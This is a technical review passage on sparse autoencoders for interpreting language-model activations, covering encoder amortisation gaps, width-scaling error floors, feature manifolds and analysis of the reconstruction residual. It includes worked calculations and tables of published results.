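The amortisation gap is the loss from using one fixed function instead of searching separately for each activation's best code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have a nonzero gap in a setting where compressed sensing can recover the codes.

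The colour directions show why. If at most two features are active, with nonnegative coefficients, then the activation h = (p, q) determines the first coefficient:

x₁ = max(0, p + |q|/√3)

Feature 1 is active whenever h points less than 120 degrees away from a₁, which is a 240-degree wedge of the plane. A ReLU encoder unit is active on one side of a straight line. No straight line separates the wedge from the rest of the plane, so for any choice of weights, the unit is either inactive on some activations where the feature is present or active on some where it is absent.

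This doesn't establish how large the gap is for a few dozen features in thousands of dimensions, where the wedges rarely matter and one-step readouts do fairly well. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained a one-pass TopK encoder together with the matrix that compresses the features, using the true codes as targets. The recovered codes predicted a second network's activations for the same features almost perfectly, as long as the number of dimensions was above the usual k log(n/k) scale. SAEs trained without the true codes only partly recovered this match. But training in the first experiment could choose feature directions that suit a one-pass readout, whereas an SAE can't change a language model's directions.

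### Encoders that take several passes

A matching-pursuit SAE, which picks its columns one at a time, uses the decoder's columns in place of separate encoder weights. Vompa proposes IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, which revises all the coefficients together. It starts from an ordinary TopK code z, and each further pass computes

z ← TopK(z + η·Dᵀ(h − b − Dz))

followed by a ReLU, where b is the decoder's offset and η a learned step size. The product of Dᵀ with the residual shows which columns could still improve the fit.

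In the earlier activation, a₁ has strength 1 and a₂ has strength 0.5. A one-step readout gives 0.75 for the first feature and misses the second. With D equal to the true dictionary, a step size of 1 and at most two active columns, IHT-SAE moves to (0.75, 0.375) after one pass, (0.94, 0.375) after two and (0.98, 0.47) after four. Matching pursuit picks a₁ at 0.75 and then a₂ at 0.375. If it stops after these two picks, both coefficients are 25% too low.

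Vompa trained these SAEs on the vision model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active columns. The table lists FVU, calculated from the published explained variance. The table's last column shows how much Qwen's prediction loss rises from its normal value of 1.98 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Encoder | FVU, CLIP | FVU, Qwen3-4B | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
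|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.300 | 0.0011 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 further passes | 0.249 | 0.0011 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 further passes | 0.242 | 0.0012 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 picks | 0.238 | 0.0010 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, matching pursuit left a residual about a fifth smaller than the one-pass encoder did. Training also changed the dictionary in each case, so some of the improvement may come from the dictionary rather than from better encoding.

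Qwen's FVU is tiny for all four, probably because a few extreme coefficients dominate the variance. Matching pursuit still cut the added loss by more than half, while 16 passes of IHT-SAE made it worse. Vompa's explanation is that the coefficients in language models fall off steeply, so it helps to subtract the largest ones before looking for the small ones. If that is right, no encoder is best for every model, and FVU alone would not have shown most of the difference here.

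### Testing the dictionary and the encoder separately

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs fail because of their encoders or their dictionaries. They generated noiseless activations from known features and withheld some combinations from training. For instance, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is above 0.5. An encoder that has learned to treat feature 2 as a sign of feature 1 will fail on the new pair.

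The paper compares this with FISTA, a fast algorithm for the LASSO, which solves each activation from scratch and so cannot learn such a tendency. Given the true dictionary, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations, with 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore still contained the information, whether the average correlation between FISTA's codes and the true features was at least 0.95, as the paper reports in one place, or at least 0.83, as it reports in another.

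They then kept the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. This should have helped a lot if one-pass encoding were the main problem, but it made no meaningful difference, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code. The dictionary's columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, which a better search for the code cannot correct.

Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary, did better on small problems. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, its correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 training examples. SAEs did not catch up, however much data they had. With up to 500 features, the classical method also scored 0.92 on the withheld combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe (a classifier trained directly on the activations).

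It failed at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, its columns had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. By the mismatch formula, 94% of a feature's energy then lies outside its learned column, so the stability theorems give no useful guarantee. At 10,000 features, the correlation had fallen to about 0.3.

On Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers trained on the codes could label text. Averaged over eight datasets, classical dictionary learning with 16,384 columns scored 95.8%, a TopK SAE 94.6% and a probe on the raw activations 95.6%. The differences are small, and the test does not withhold combinations of concepts, since no public benchmark for natural text does. The test shows that solving for each code separately is practical at this size, but it is weak evidence about whether the columns match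 the true features.

### A larger synthetic test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 features are active at a time. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 form hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Each direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, roughly what they estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They add no noise to the activations.

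This problem would be solvable if the dictionary were known. The coherence theorem covers only one active feature at this level of overlap, but the LASSO can identify up to 37 according to Wainwright's formula for random dictionaries, and the noiseless limit for ℓ1 minimisation is about 116. The average activation has 34 active features, which is below both limits, although some activations will have more than 37.

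The SAEs had 4,096 columns, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because, they argue, SAEs on real language models are always too narrow as well. They scored each column as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The Matryoshka SAE, whose first few columns must also give a good reconstruction on their own, scored highest, at about 0.88, but explained less variance than its rivals.

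Logistic probes trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Like one unit of an SAE encoder, a logistic probe applies a linear map and a threshold. A one-pass encoder can therefore score at least 0.974, and most of the SAEs' shortfall comes from what they learn when trained without labels. The comparison is approximate because an SAE's columns need not match the most frequent features, but it agrees with the experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which replacing the encoder barely helped.

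A rough calculation suggests why the matching-pursuit SAEs overfitted in this benchmark, and why they overfitted more when the features had fewer dimensions. If the residual is pure noise, the best of 4,096 random columns still removes about 1.7% of its energy in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. The encoder repeats this search for every column it is allowed to use, and more overlap between columns gives it more chances to improve the fit with columns that are not part of the signal. A one-pass encoder cannot use its residual to choose columns, which limits both its accuracy and this kind of overfitting.

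Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs fail because of their design and training, since the features in the benchmark really are linear directions. That seems right for the benchmark as a whole, but the dictionaries have fewer columns than the benchmark has features, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure would remain if the SAEs had a column for every feature.

### Which guarantees transfer

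| Guarantee | Status for a trained SAE |
|---|---|
| Sparse codes on D with small residuals must be close to each other | Transfers to any encoder if δ₂ₖ of D is below 1, but is uninformative at an FVU of 0.2 |
| Worst-case error bounds for BPDN on D | Transfer if D meets the conditions, with mismatch and missing features counted as noise; one pair of near-copies breaks the condition on δ₂ₖ |
| Smaller errors for random noise | Untested, since they depend on how the residual is directed relative to the columns |
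| Exact recovery by the SAE's own encoder | Fails in general, even with the true dictionary |
| Closeness of D to the true dictionary | Proved for some minima and for small errors; SAEs often fail on synthetic data |

Part of the untested row can be tested by computing the inner products between a trained SAE's residual and all the columns of D. For random noise, the largest would be around σ√(2 log m), with σ estimated from the residual's length. A much larger value for an unused column would mean that the encoder could have improved the reconstruction by using that column. Uniformly small values would rule this out, but they would not show whether the residual is noise or features that have no column in D.

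## Does the reconstruction error stop falling as the dictionary grows?

In the main published measurements, the error is still falling at the largest dictionary sizes, but each doubling reduces it less than a simple power law would predict. Predicting whether it would eventually level off requires extrapolating beyond those sizes.

A width-scaling experiment trains several SAEs on the same layer at the same sparsity level, changing only the number of columns m, and measures the FVU of each on text that it did not see in training. If the FVU follows a power law, A·m^(−α), every doubling of m multiplies it by the same factor, and the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the line bends and flattens, a better description may be

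FVU = B + A·m^(−α)

where only the excess over B shrinks by a constant factor. B is the fitted error floor. Nobody measures it directly, because the fit infers B from how quickly the improvements get smaller. With three widths, each double the last, and errors y₁, y₂ and y₃, the curve passes through all three points and gives

B = y₁ − (y₁ − y₂)² / ((y₁ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₃))

B also can't be the limit at infinite width, because the error there would be zero. At best, the error stays close to B at any width people could build. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

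### The fits on GPT-4

The question began with Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs to convergence on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their fit for the FVU is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log m − 0.042 log k log m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

The second term is the floor, which depends only weakly on the number of active columns k. For k = 32 the formula becomes

FVU = 0.199 + 1.49·m^(−0.163)

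At 65,536 columns this gives an FVU of 0.445, more than half of which would still fall as the dictionary widens. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 24 trillion columns, so the floor is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

Gao and colleagues also fitted the best error achievable with a given amount of training compute C, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

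Unlimited compute would allow unlimited width and full convergence, so the two constants should agree at the same k. But even at k = 512, the first formula gives 0.157, well above the second constant of 0.09. The second constant is also even further from the data than the first, and an SAE would need about 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute to come within 0.01 of it.

Adding a constant improved both fits substantially, although Gao and colleagues say it was not clear to them at first that there should be one. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. Their test on Gaussian data gives an exponent close to zero for such noise, which would bend the curve without producing a true constant.

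Their largest SAE, with 16 million columns, could have tested the extrapolation. They trained it on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to reach convergence, so they left it out of the width series. Replacing GPT-4's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### The fit on Gemma 2 9B

Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B it includes seven widths, from 16,384 columns to about a million. For each width they took the SAE with L0 closest to 60, and their fit is

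FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·m^(−0.317)

This gives an error of about 0.31 at 16,384 columns and 0.22 at 2²⁰. The constant makes up 60% of the error at the smallest width and 85% at the largest, so the extrapolation is much shorter here than for GPT-4. They also found that the part of the residual that is not a linear function of the activation stayed roughly constant across these widths.

The GPT-4 formula gives a floor of 0.189 at k = 60, almost the same as 0.186. I would not read much into this similarity, because the models, SAE designs and exponents (0.189 and 0.317) all differ.

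Engels and colleagues also compared pairs of layer-20 SAEs token by token. They multiplied the squared length of the narrower SAE's residual by a single constant for each pair and tested how well this predicted the squared length of the wider SAE's residual on the same token. The predictions were good for all pairs, though less so when the widths were far apart. Wide SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as narrow ones do, so researchers could use a narrow SAE to predict where a wider one will have large errors.

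Either an error floor or a power law without a floor would explain this result. If widening the dictionary reduced every token's error by the same factor, each token's error under the small SAE would perfectly predict its error under the large one, and the average error could still fall towards zero. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that wider dictionaries fix some tokens completely and leave the rest unchanged.

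### How well do the data determine the constant?

Seven points are not many for a curve with three free parameters. To see how much room they leave, replace the constant with a second power law that falls very slowly:

FVU = 0.266·m^(−0.02) + 4.21·m^(−0.394)

At all seven widths, this curve is within 0.0003 of the fit by Engels and colleagues, but it has no floor.

| Columns | Power law plus constant | Two power laws |
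|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| 10¹² | 0.186 | 0.153 |

No realistic experiment at the measured widths could tell these curves apart. The SAEs do not have exactly the same L0, and that alone could shift the points by more than 0.0003. The difference between the curves hardly matters when deciding whether to train a wider SAE, because either curve implies very little improvement. It matters more for explaining the residual, since a slow decline could come from a long tail of rare features that wider dictionaries continue to capture.

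Newer measurements show how sensitive the constant is. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of four widths on layer 15 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B, using three training budgets and an average of 32 active columns. The table shows the lowest FVU for each combination of width and budget, calculated from their explained variance.

| Columns | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
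|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| 32k | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
| 64k | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| 128k | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.280 |

Applying the three-point formula to the three narrowest SAEs at the largest budget gives a floor of 0.216. Changing the middle value from 0.319 to 0.317 would raise the floor to 0.257, and changing it to 0.321 would lower the floor to 0.009. Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE only once, so their results don't show whether a second run would differ by 0.002.

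The table also shows that insufficient training can look like an error floor. With 128 million tokens, going from 32k to 128k columns lowers the FVU by only 0.012, and the curve seems to be levelling off. With 1.28 billion tokens, the same change lowers it by 0.039. Wide dictionaries need more training, so too small a budget raises their FVU the most. Even at 1.28 billion tokens, the widest SAE may not have finished improving, since doubling the budget from 640 million lowered its FVU by 0.009, compared with 0.001 for the narrowest.

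More passes over the same activations do not fully make up for having too few different ones. At the largest budget, an SAE with 16k columns needed about 20 million different activations to come close to its best result, and one with 128k columns needed about 160 million. If that trend continued, an SAE with a million columns would need about 1.3 billion.

Koriagin and colleagues fitted all 96 of their runs with a formula that has separate terms for width and training data. The formula caps explained variance at 0.760, which puts a floor of 0.24 on FVU. The lowest FVU they measured was 0.28. Recomputing the predictions at the largest budget shows that the formula overestimates explained variance by about 0.007 at the narrowest width and underestimates it by about 0.005 at the widest. The measured error is therefore falling faster with width than the formula predicts, and the real floor, if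 there is one, is probably below 0.24. The 0.24 figure also applies only to this sparsity level. On the same layer, a JumpReLU SAE with about 100 active columns and a width of 32k reached an FVU of 0.237.

Gemma Scope may have the same problem with training. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that its training budgets vary with dictionary width, so fits to it describe the SAEs that Google released rather than SAEs trained equally close to convergence. They analysed 844 of these SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have only two widths, which is too few to fit an error floor. The team could fit one at only six layers, and two of those, layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, have just three widths each, which leaves no data to check the shape of the curve.

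### Features that occupy curves and surfaces

The scaling curve also depends on the shape of the features. So far we have assumed that each feature is a single direction, but days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle. A feature that takes values on a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. An SAE can reconstruct a circle with a few dictionary columns that span its plane, or it can place many columns around the circle, each active only on a short arc. The second solution, called tiling, uses fewer active columns per input but a larger share of the dictionary.

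Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when tiling becomes a problem. In their model, the i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and giving it nᵢ columns reduces its loss to nᵢ^(−β). The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Training distributes m columns to minimise the sum of these losses, each weighted by how often the feature occurs.

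A feature that lies along one direction needs only one dictionary column. The best SAE with m columns then learns the m most common features, and the loss from the remaining features falls as m^(−α).

With manifolds, the best distribution is the one where an extra column would be equally useful anywhere. Setting the marginal gains equal gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one column grows in proportion to m, as before. If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below −1, and the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of features learned grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as m^(−β). For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many columns learns five times as many features, but its loss is only 11% lower. On a plot covering two orders of magnitude, a decline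 this slow could easily be mistaken for a floor.

A single, very common manifold can sharply limit how many features an SAE finds. Michaud and colleagues simulated one such manifold among ordinary features, and in the harmful regime an SAE with 100 million columns found only 3 million features. They assume that each column serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which they accept is not true in practice.

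Michaud and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to find realistic values of β. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 columns, with β around 0.05. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as it would for a feature that varies in strength, the SAEs stopped tiling. They used about two columns per dimension, one for each sign, and further columns brought no benefit. This geometry is probably more realistic, and Michaud and colleagues consider it the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

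Evidence from real SAEs is inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often each column is active against its rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. This seems to be a mistake. In their model the slope is −(1 + α), so the measured slopes would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. But the slope must become steeper for rarer features, or the expected number of active features would be infinite. How very wide dictionaries scale depends on this tail, which has not been measured.

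Tiling should also leave many columns pointing in nearly the same direction. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found at most about 100 columns with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, the neighbours were dead. This makes dense tiling of circles unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against tiling on manifolds with more dimensions, because 10,000 columns pointing in random directions in eight dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.93 to their nearest neighbours.

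Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature itself causes some reconstruction error, because a few columns span a flat subspace and a curved surface bends away from it. They trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 columns on each of 150 artificial manifolds, whose curvature and dimension they could vary independently. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, while curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

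Among the six Gemma layers with a fitted floor, those with higher curvature and dimension also had higher floors. With only three layers per model, a given ordering would match in both models by chance one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and leave open whether the residual would persist at infinite width.

A rough estimate suggests that curvature would make the error fall as a slow power law rather than level off at a constant. Suppose an SAE covers a manifold of dimension D with flat patches of radius r. The surface departs from each patch in proportion to r², so the squared error is proportional to r⁴. The number of patches, and so the number of columns m, grows as r^(−D), so the squared error falls as m^(−4/D). With D = 200 the exponent is 0.02, the same as for the slow term in the curve without a floor.

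## What does the leftover error contain?

An SAE with a million columns on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B still leaves an FVU of about 0.22, and widening it further would help very little. To find out what this error contains, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the activation with a linear regression. The regression predicted much of the error, so they split each residual into the part the regression predicts and the part it misses, and tested whether the two behave differently. The numerical results in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

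### Splitting the residual with a regression

Write r = h − ĥ for the residual. The regression finds the matrix L and offset g that minimise the average of ‖Lh + g − r‖². Its prediction is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error:

linear error = Lh + g

nonlinear error = r − (Lh + g)

The nonlinear FVU is the variance of the nonlinear error divided by the variance of the activation. It is the FVU that would remain if we added the linear error back to the SAE's reconstruction.

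Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations per layer, and they fitted each regression on 150,000 of them and tested it on the other 97,000. They studied 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

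The R² of the predicted error vector (the share of variance predicted, averaged over the d coordinates) ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active columns. The prediction did more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. The cosine similarity between the linear error and the activation was only about 0.5, whereas it would be 1 if every reconstruction were just the activation shortened by 10%.

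At a fixed sparsity level, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across SAE widths in layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the middle layers with the most SAEs. For layer 20 with about 60 active columns, it was near 0.122. The width-scaling fit for the same SAEs has a higher floor, 0.186, so if both trends continued, some linear error would remain however wide the SAE became. Combining the two fits gives the following breakdown.

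| Columns | Error that falls with width | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Limit of the fit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

The same pattern appeared for individual tokens. Across 100 sampled tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAE got wider, while each token's nonlinear error stayed about the same size. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but those layers have too few SAEs to confirm the trend.

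### Why the length of the residual is so predictable

A second regression predicts only the squared length of the residual. The paper's summary gives an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, but the paper also describes low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. The full activation predicted the squared length much better than token identity, the number of active columns, the length of the activation or the model's loss did, except in the earliest layers, where token identity did better.

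A linear function of the activation can predict the residual's squared length. Suppose the residual consists of two perpendicular features, with unit vectors a₁ and a₂ and strengths 1 and 2 when active. Its squared length is then 0, 1, 4 or 5, depending on which features are active. The inner product of the residual with a₁ + 2a₂ equals the squared length in each case. If the SAE's other features are perpendicular to these two, the inner product of the whole activation with a₁ + 2a₂ also equals it.

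The prediction is no longer perfect when a feature's strength varies. For strengths drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the paper gives a correlation of 0.73, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, since its formula gives 0.90. The prediction fails completely for a feature whose coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative, because flipping the sign changes the inner product but not the length.

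Engels and colleagues therefore interpret a predictable length as a sign that a vector is a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. As a check, they fitted the same regression to SAE reconstructions, whose features they knew. The regression's weight for each feature was close to that feature's average strength, as the argument implies.

### A simulation with known contents

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that the residual has three sources: features the SAE has not learned, a dense component (which could be noise or anything else that a few directions cannot represent), and error that the SAE itself introduces through wrong coefficients or inaccurate columns. They also assume that no linear function of the activation can predict the error the SAE introduces.

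Under these assumptions, the nonlinear FVU estimates the introduced error. Total FVU approaches a floor as the SAE learns more features, and the dense component is the gap between that floor and the nonlinear FVU. For layer 20, this gap is 0.064, as shown in the table.

To test these estimates on activations with known contents, they used the reconstructions of an SAE with 16,384 columns and about 68 active columns per input. Each reconstruction is a sparse sum of the SAE's columns, with realistic directions and firing patterns. They hid some of the columns to imitate a narrower SAE, added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to imitate the introduced error. The table shows how strongly each estimate correlated with the amount of each type of noise.

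| Noise added to | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The activations | 0.984 | 0.142 |
| The SAE's output | 0.099 | 0.904 |

Each estimate tracked the kind of noise it was meant to measure. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error of real SAEs is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

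The simulation cannot confirm the assumption about introduced error, because the independent noise added to the output is unpredictable by construction. A real SAE's errors may be partly predictable. For example, an SAE that found every feature but returned all coefficients 10% too small would leave a residual of 0.1h, ignoring the offset. The regression would count all of this residual as linear error, although the SAE had missed no features. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that the estimated dense component is too large whenever some of the introduced error is linearly predictable. The table also reports correlations, which would be just as high if an estimate were always half the true amount.

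### Missing features can end up in either part

In a second simulation, Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the features. They added no noise, so the nonlinear FVU should have been zero. Instead, as they left out more features, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear error together followed a parabola with its minimum in the middle. They suggest that random directions lack the structure of real features.

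A short calculation explains the parabola. Suppose the SAE reconstructs its own features perfectly, the missing features are independent of them, and both groups spread their variance evenly over all directions. Let q be the missing features' share of the activation's variance. In every direction, a fraction q of the variation in h then comes from missing features, so, leaving averages aside, the best linear prediction of the residual is simply qh. This prediction has a variance of q² relative to the activation, and the residual has a variance of q. The difference is

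nonlinear FVU = q(1 − q)

which is a parabola with its maximum at q = 1/2. Everything missing from the reconstruction is an ordinary linear feature, but the regression assigns only a fraction q of the residual to the linear error. The nonlinear error is (1 − q) times the missing features' contribution minus q times that of the learned features, so it even contains features that the SAE recovered perfectly.

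The same thing happens, less severely, whenever learned and missing features share directions. The regression can isolate the missing features only if they lie in directions that the learned features barely use. The first simulation probably came closer to meeting this condition, because its directions came from a trained SAE.

Real SAEs don't match the extreme case of evenly spread directions either. In that case, the linear error would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation instead of 0.5, and an FVU of 0.311 would include a nonlinear part of 0.214 instead of 0.122. Real residuals must therefore be concentrated in particular directions, which fits Engels and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces. But there is no reason to think that missing and learned features are completely separate, since superposition means feature directions overlap.

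Engels and colleagues infer that missing features must be in the linear error, because it shrinks as SAEs learn more features while the nonlinear FVU stays constant. The formula also weakens this inference. Suppose missing features make up 60% of the variance in some directions, and a wider SAE reduces this to 40%. As a fraction of the variance in those directions, the linear error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, while the nonlinear error is 0.24 for both SAEs. This matches the observed pattern, even though missing features contribute to both errors in both SAEs.

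There is a more general way to see what the nonlinear error is. Let Fh + f be the best linear prediction of the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. The activation predicts itself perfectly, so the best linear prediction of r = h − ĥ is h − (Fh + f). Subtracting this from r gives

nonlinear error = Fh + f − ĥ

The nonlinear error is the negative of the part of the reconstruction that is not a linear function of the activation. An SAE that returned the same vector for every token would have no nonlinear error, even though its FVU would be 1. An SAE has to be nonlinear to separate more features than there are dimensions, so we should expect some nonlinear error from any SAE that does this imperfectly.

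Shi and colleagues warn against reading the name too literally, because the split is relative to a linear predictor. The remainder need not consist of nonlinear features, and the predictable part need not consist of interpretable ones. The calculation with random directions illustrates the first point. The second holds because the regression uses only averages, variances and covariances. If Gaussian noise with the same covariance replaced the missing features, and the reconstruction stayed the same, R² and the nonlinear FVU would not change.

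### Tests on the two parts

Engels and colleagues tested in several ways whether the two parts differ. First they repeated the length prediction for the activation, the reconstruction, the residual and its two parts. The squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable. The squared length of the linear error was notably more predictable than that of the nonlinear error, which they take as evidence that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of linear features. This evidence is fairly weak, because the squared length of a sum of features could also be hard to predict if the features overlap a lot or have coefficients of both signs.

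Next, they trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. Both errors came from a layer-20 SAE with 16,384 columns, about 60 of them active, and they describe the two errors as about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59.

Both values are high, and we can't tell from a gap of 0.05 how many features either SAE found. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, SAEs with an FVU of only about 0.33 recovered almost none of the true features. Comparing each part with Gaussian noise of the same covariance would help more, because it would show how well an SAE can reconstruct such data when there are no features to find.

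They also compared how interpretable the new columns were by having Llama 3.1 70B describe each column and then predict its activity from the description. The average score over 1,000 random columns from each SAE was about 5 percentage points higher for the linear error, whether the column was weakly or strongly active.

This kind of score depends little on whether the columns point in the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A 5-point difference is larger than this gap, but it comes from one pair of SAEs.

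The first of the new SAEs was trained on the linear error, Lh + g, where L transforms the whole activation, including the features that the original SAE had already learned. With random directions, the linear error is a smaller copy of the activation, so an SAE trained on it would learn the same features again. The real linear error has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so it is far from a copy, but some of the interpretable columns may still represent old features. Comparing the new columns with the original dictionary, after allowing for the effect of L, would help to show whether they do.

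The language model's predictions get worse when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. In the last test, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much the predictions recovered. They tested all layer-20 SAEs of the 9B model that had either about 60 active columns or a width of 16,384. Each part improved the predictions roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the linear error. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, whatever it consists of.

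### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error comes from a poor encoder, a better search for the code should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit that readjusts the coefficients of all the chosen columns after each pick. For each activation, gradient pursuit could use as many columns as the original encoder had.

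Gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that it corrected easy linear errors, such as coefficients that were too small. On synthetic data, replacing the encoder of a trained SAE with a slower solver did not help much either.

This makes it unlikely that the encoder causes much of the nonlinear error. Inaccurate columns, the other source of introduced error, could still contribute, because gradient pursuit used the same dictionary. Missing features could too, since a better code cannot represent a feature that has no column. Gradient pursuit is also greedy, so it may miss the best code with the same number of columns.

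The second attempt used information from elsewhere in the network. In Gemma 2, the activation after a layer is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in between. Engels and colleagues used reconstructions from SAEs trained on these components to predict the error at layer 20. Each component's reconstruction predicted between 4% and 14% of the variance of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the variance of the whole residual.

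So SAEs at earlier points contain some information that the layer-20 reconstruction lacks. This information could help researchers trace how a model computes its output, which currently involves large unexplained error terms. Most of the nonlinear error is still unexplained.

The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction did much better, predicting 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues caution that this may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. The nonlinear error equals Fh + f − ĥ by the identity above, so it contains the reconstruction with a minus sign, and the two must be correlated unless the nonlinear error is zero.

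### Averages over coordinates

Engels and colleagues write in their abstract that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues object that this figure averages R² over coordinates, which need not equal the predictable share of the total variance.

For example, suppose the residual has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. If the regression predicts 90% of the variance in the first and 10% in the second, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression has predicted 82% of the total variance. If the two percentages are swapped, the average is still 0.5, but the share of the total variance falls to 18%. Rotating the axes can also change the average R², because it changes the variance in each coordinate, even though the residual and its prediction remain the same vectors.

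The nonlinear FVU may have the same problem, because Engels and colleagues state that they average R² over coordinates whenever they predict a vector. The remaining linear error of 0.064 in the table above is the difference between two fitted values, so it would be unreliable if one were an average over coordinates and the other a share of total variance. Such an inconsistency might also explain the discrepancy for the 16,384-column SAE, where the two parts of the error were about equal but the fits make the linear part about one and a half times as large.

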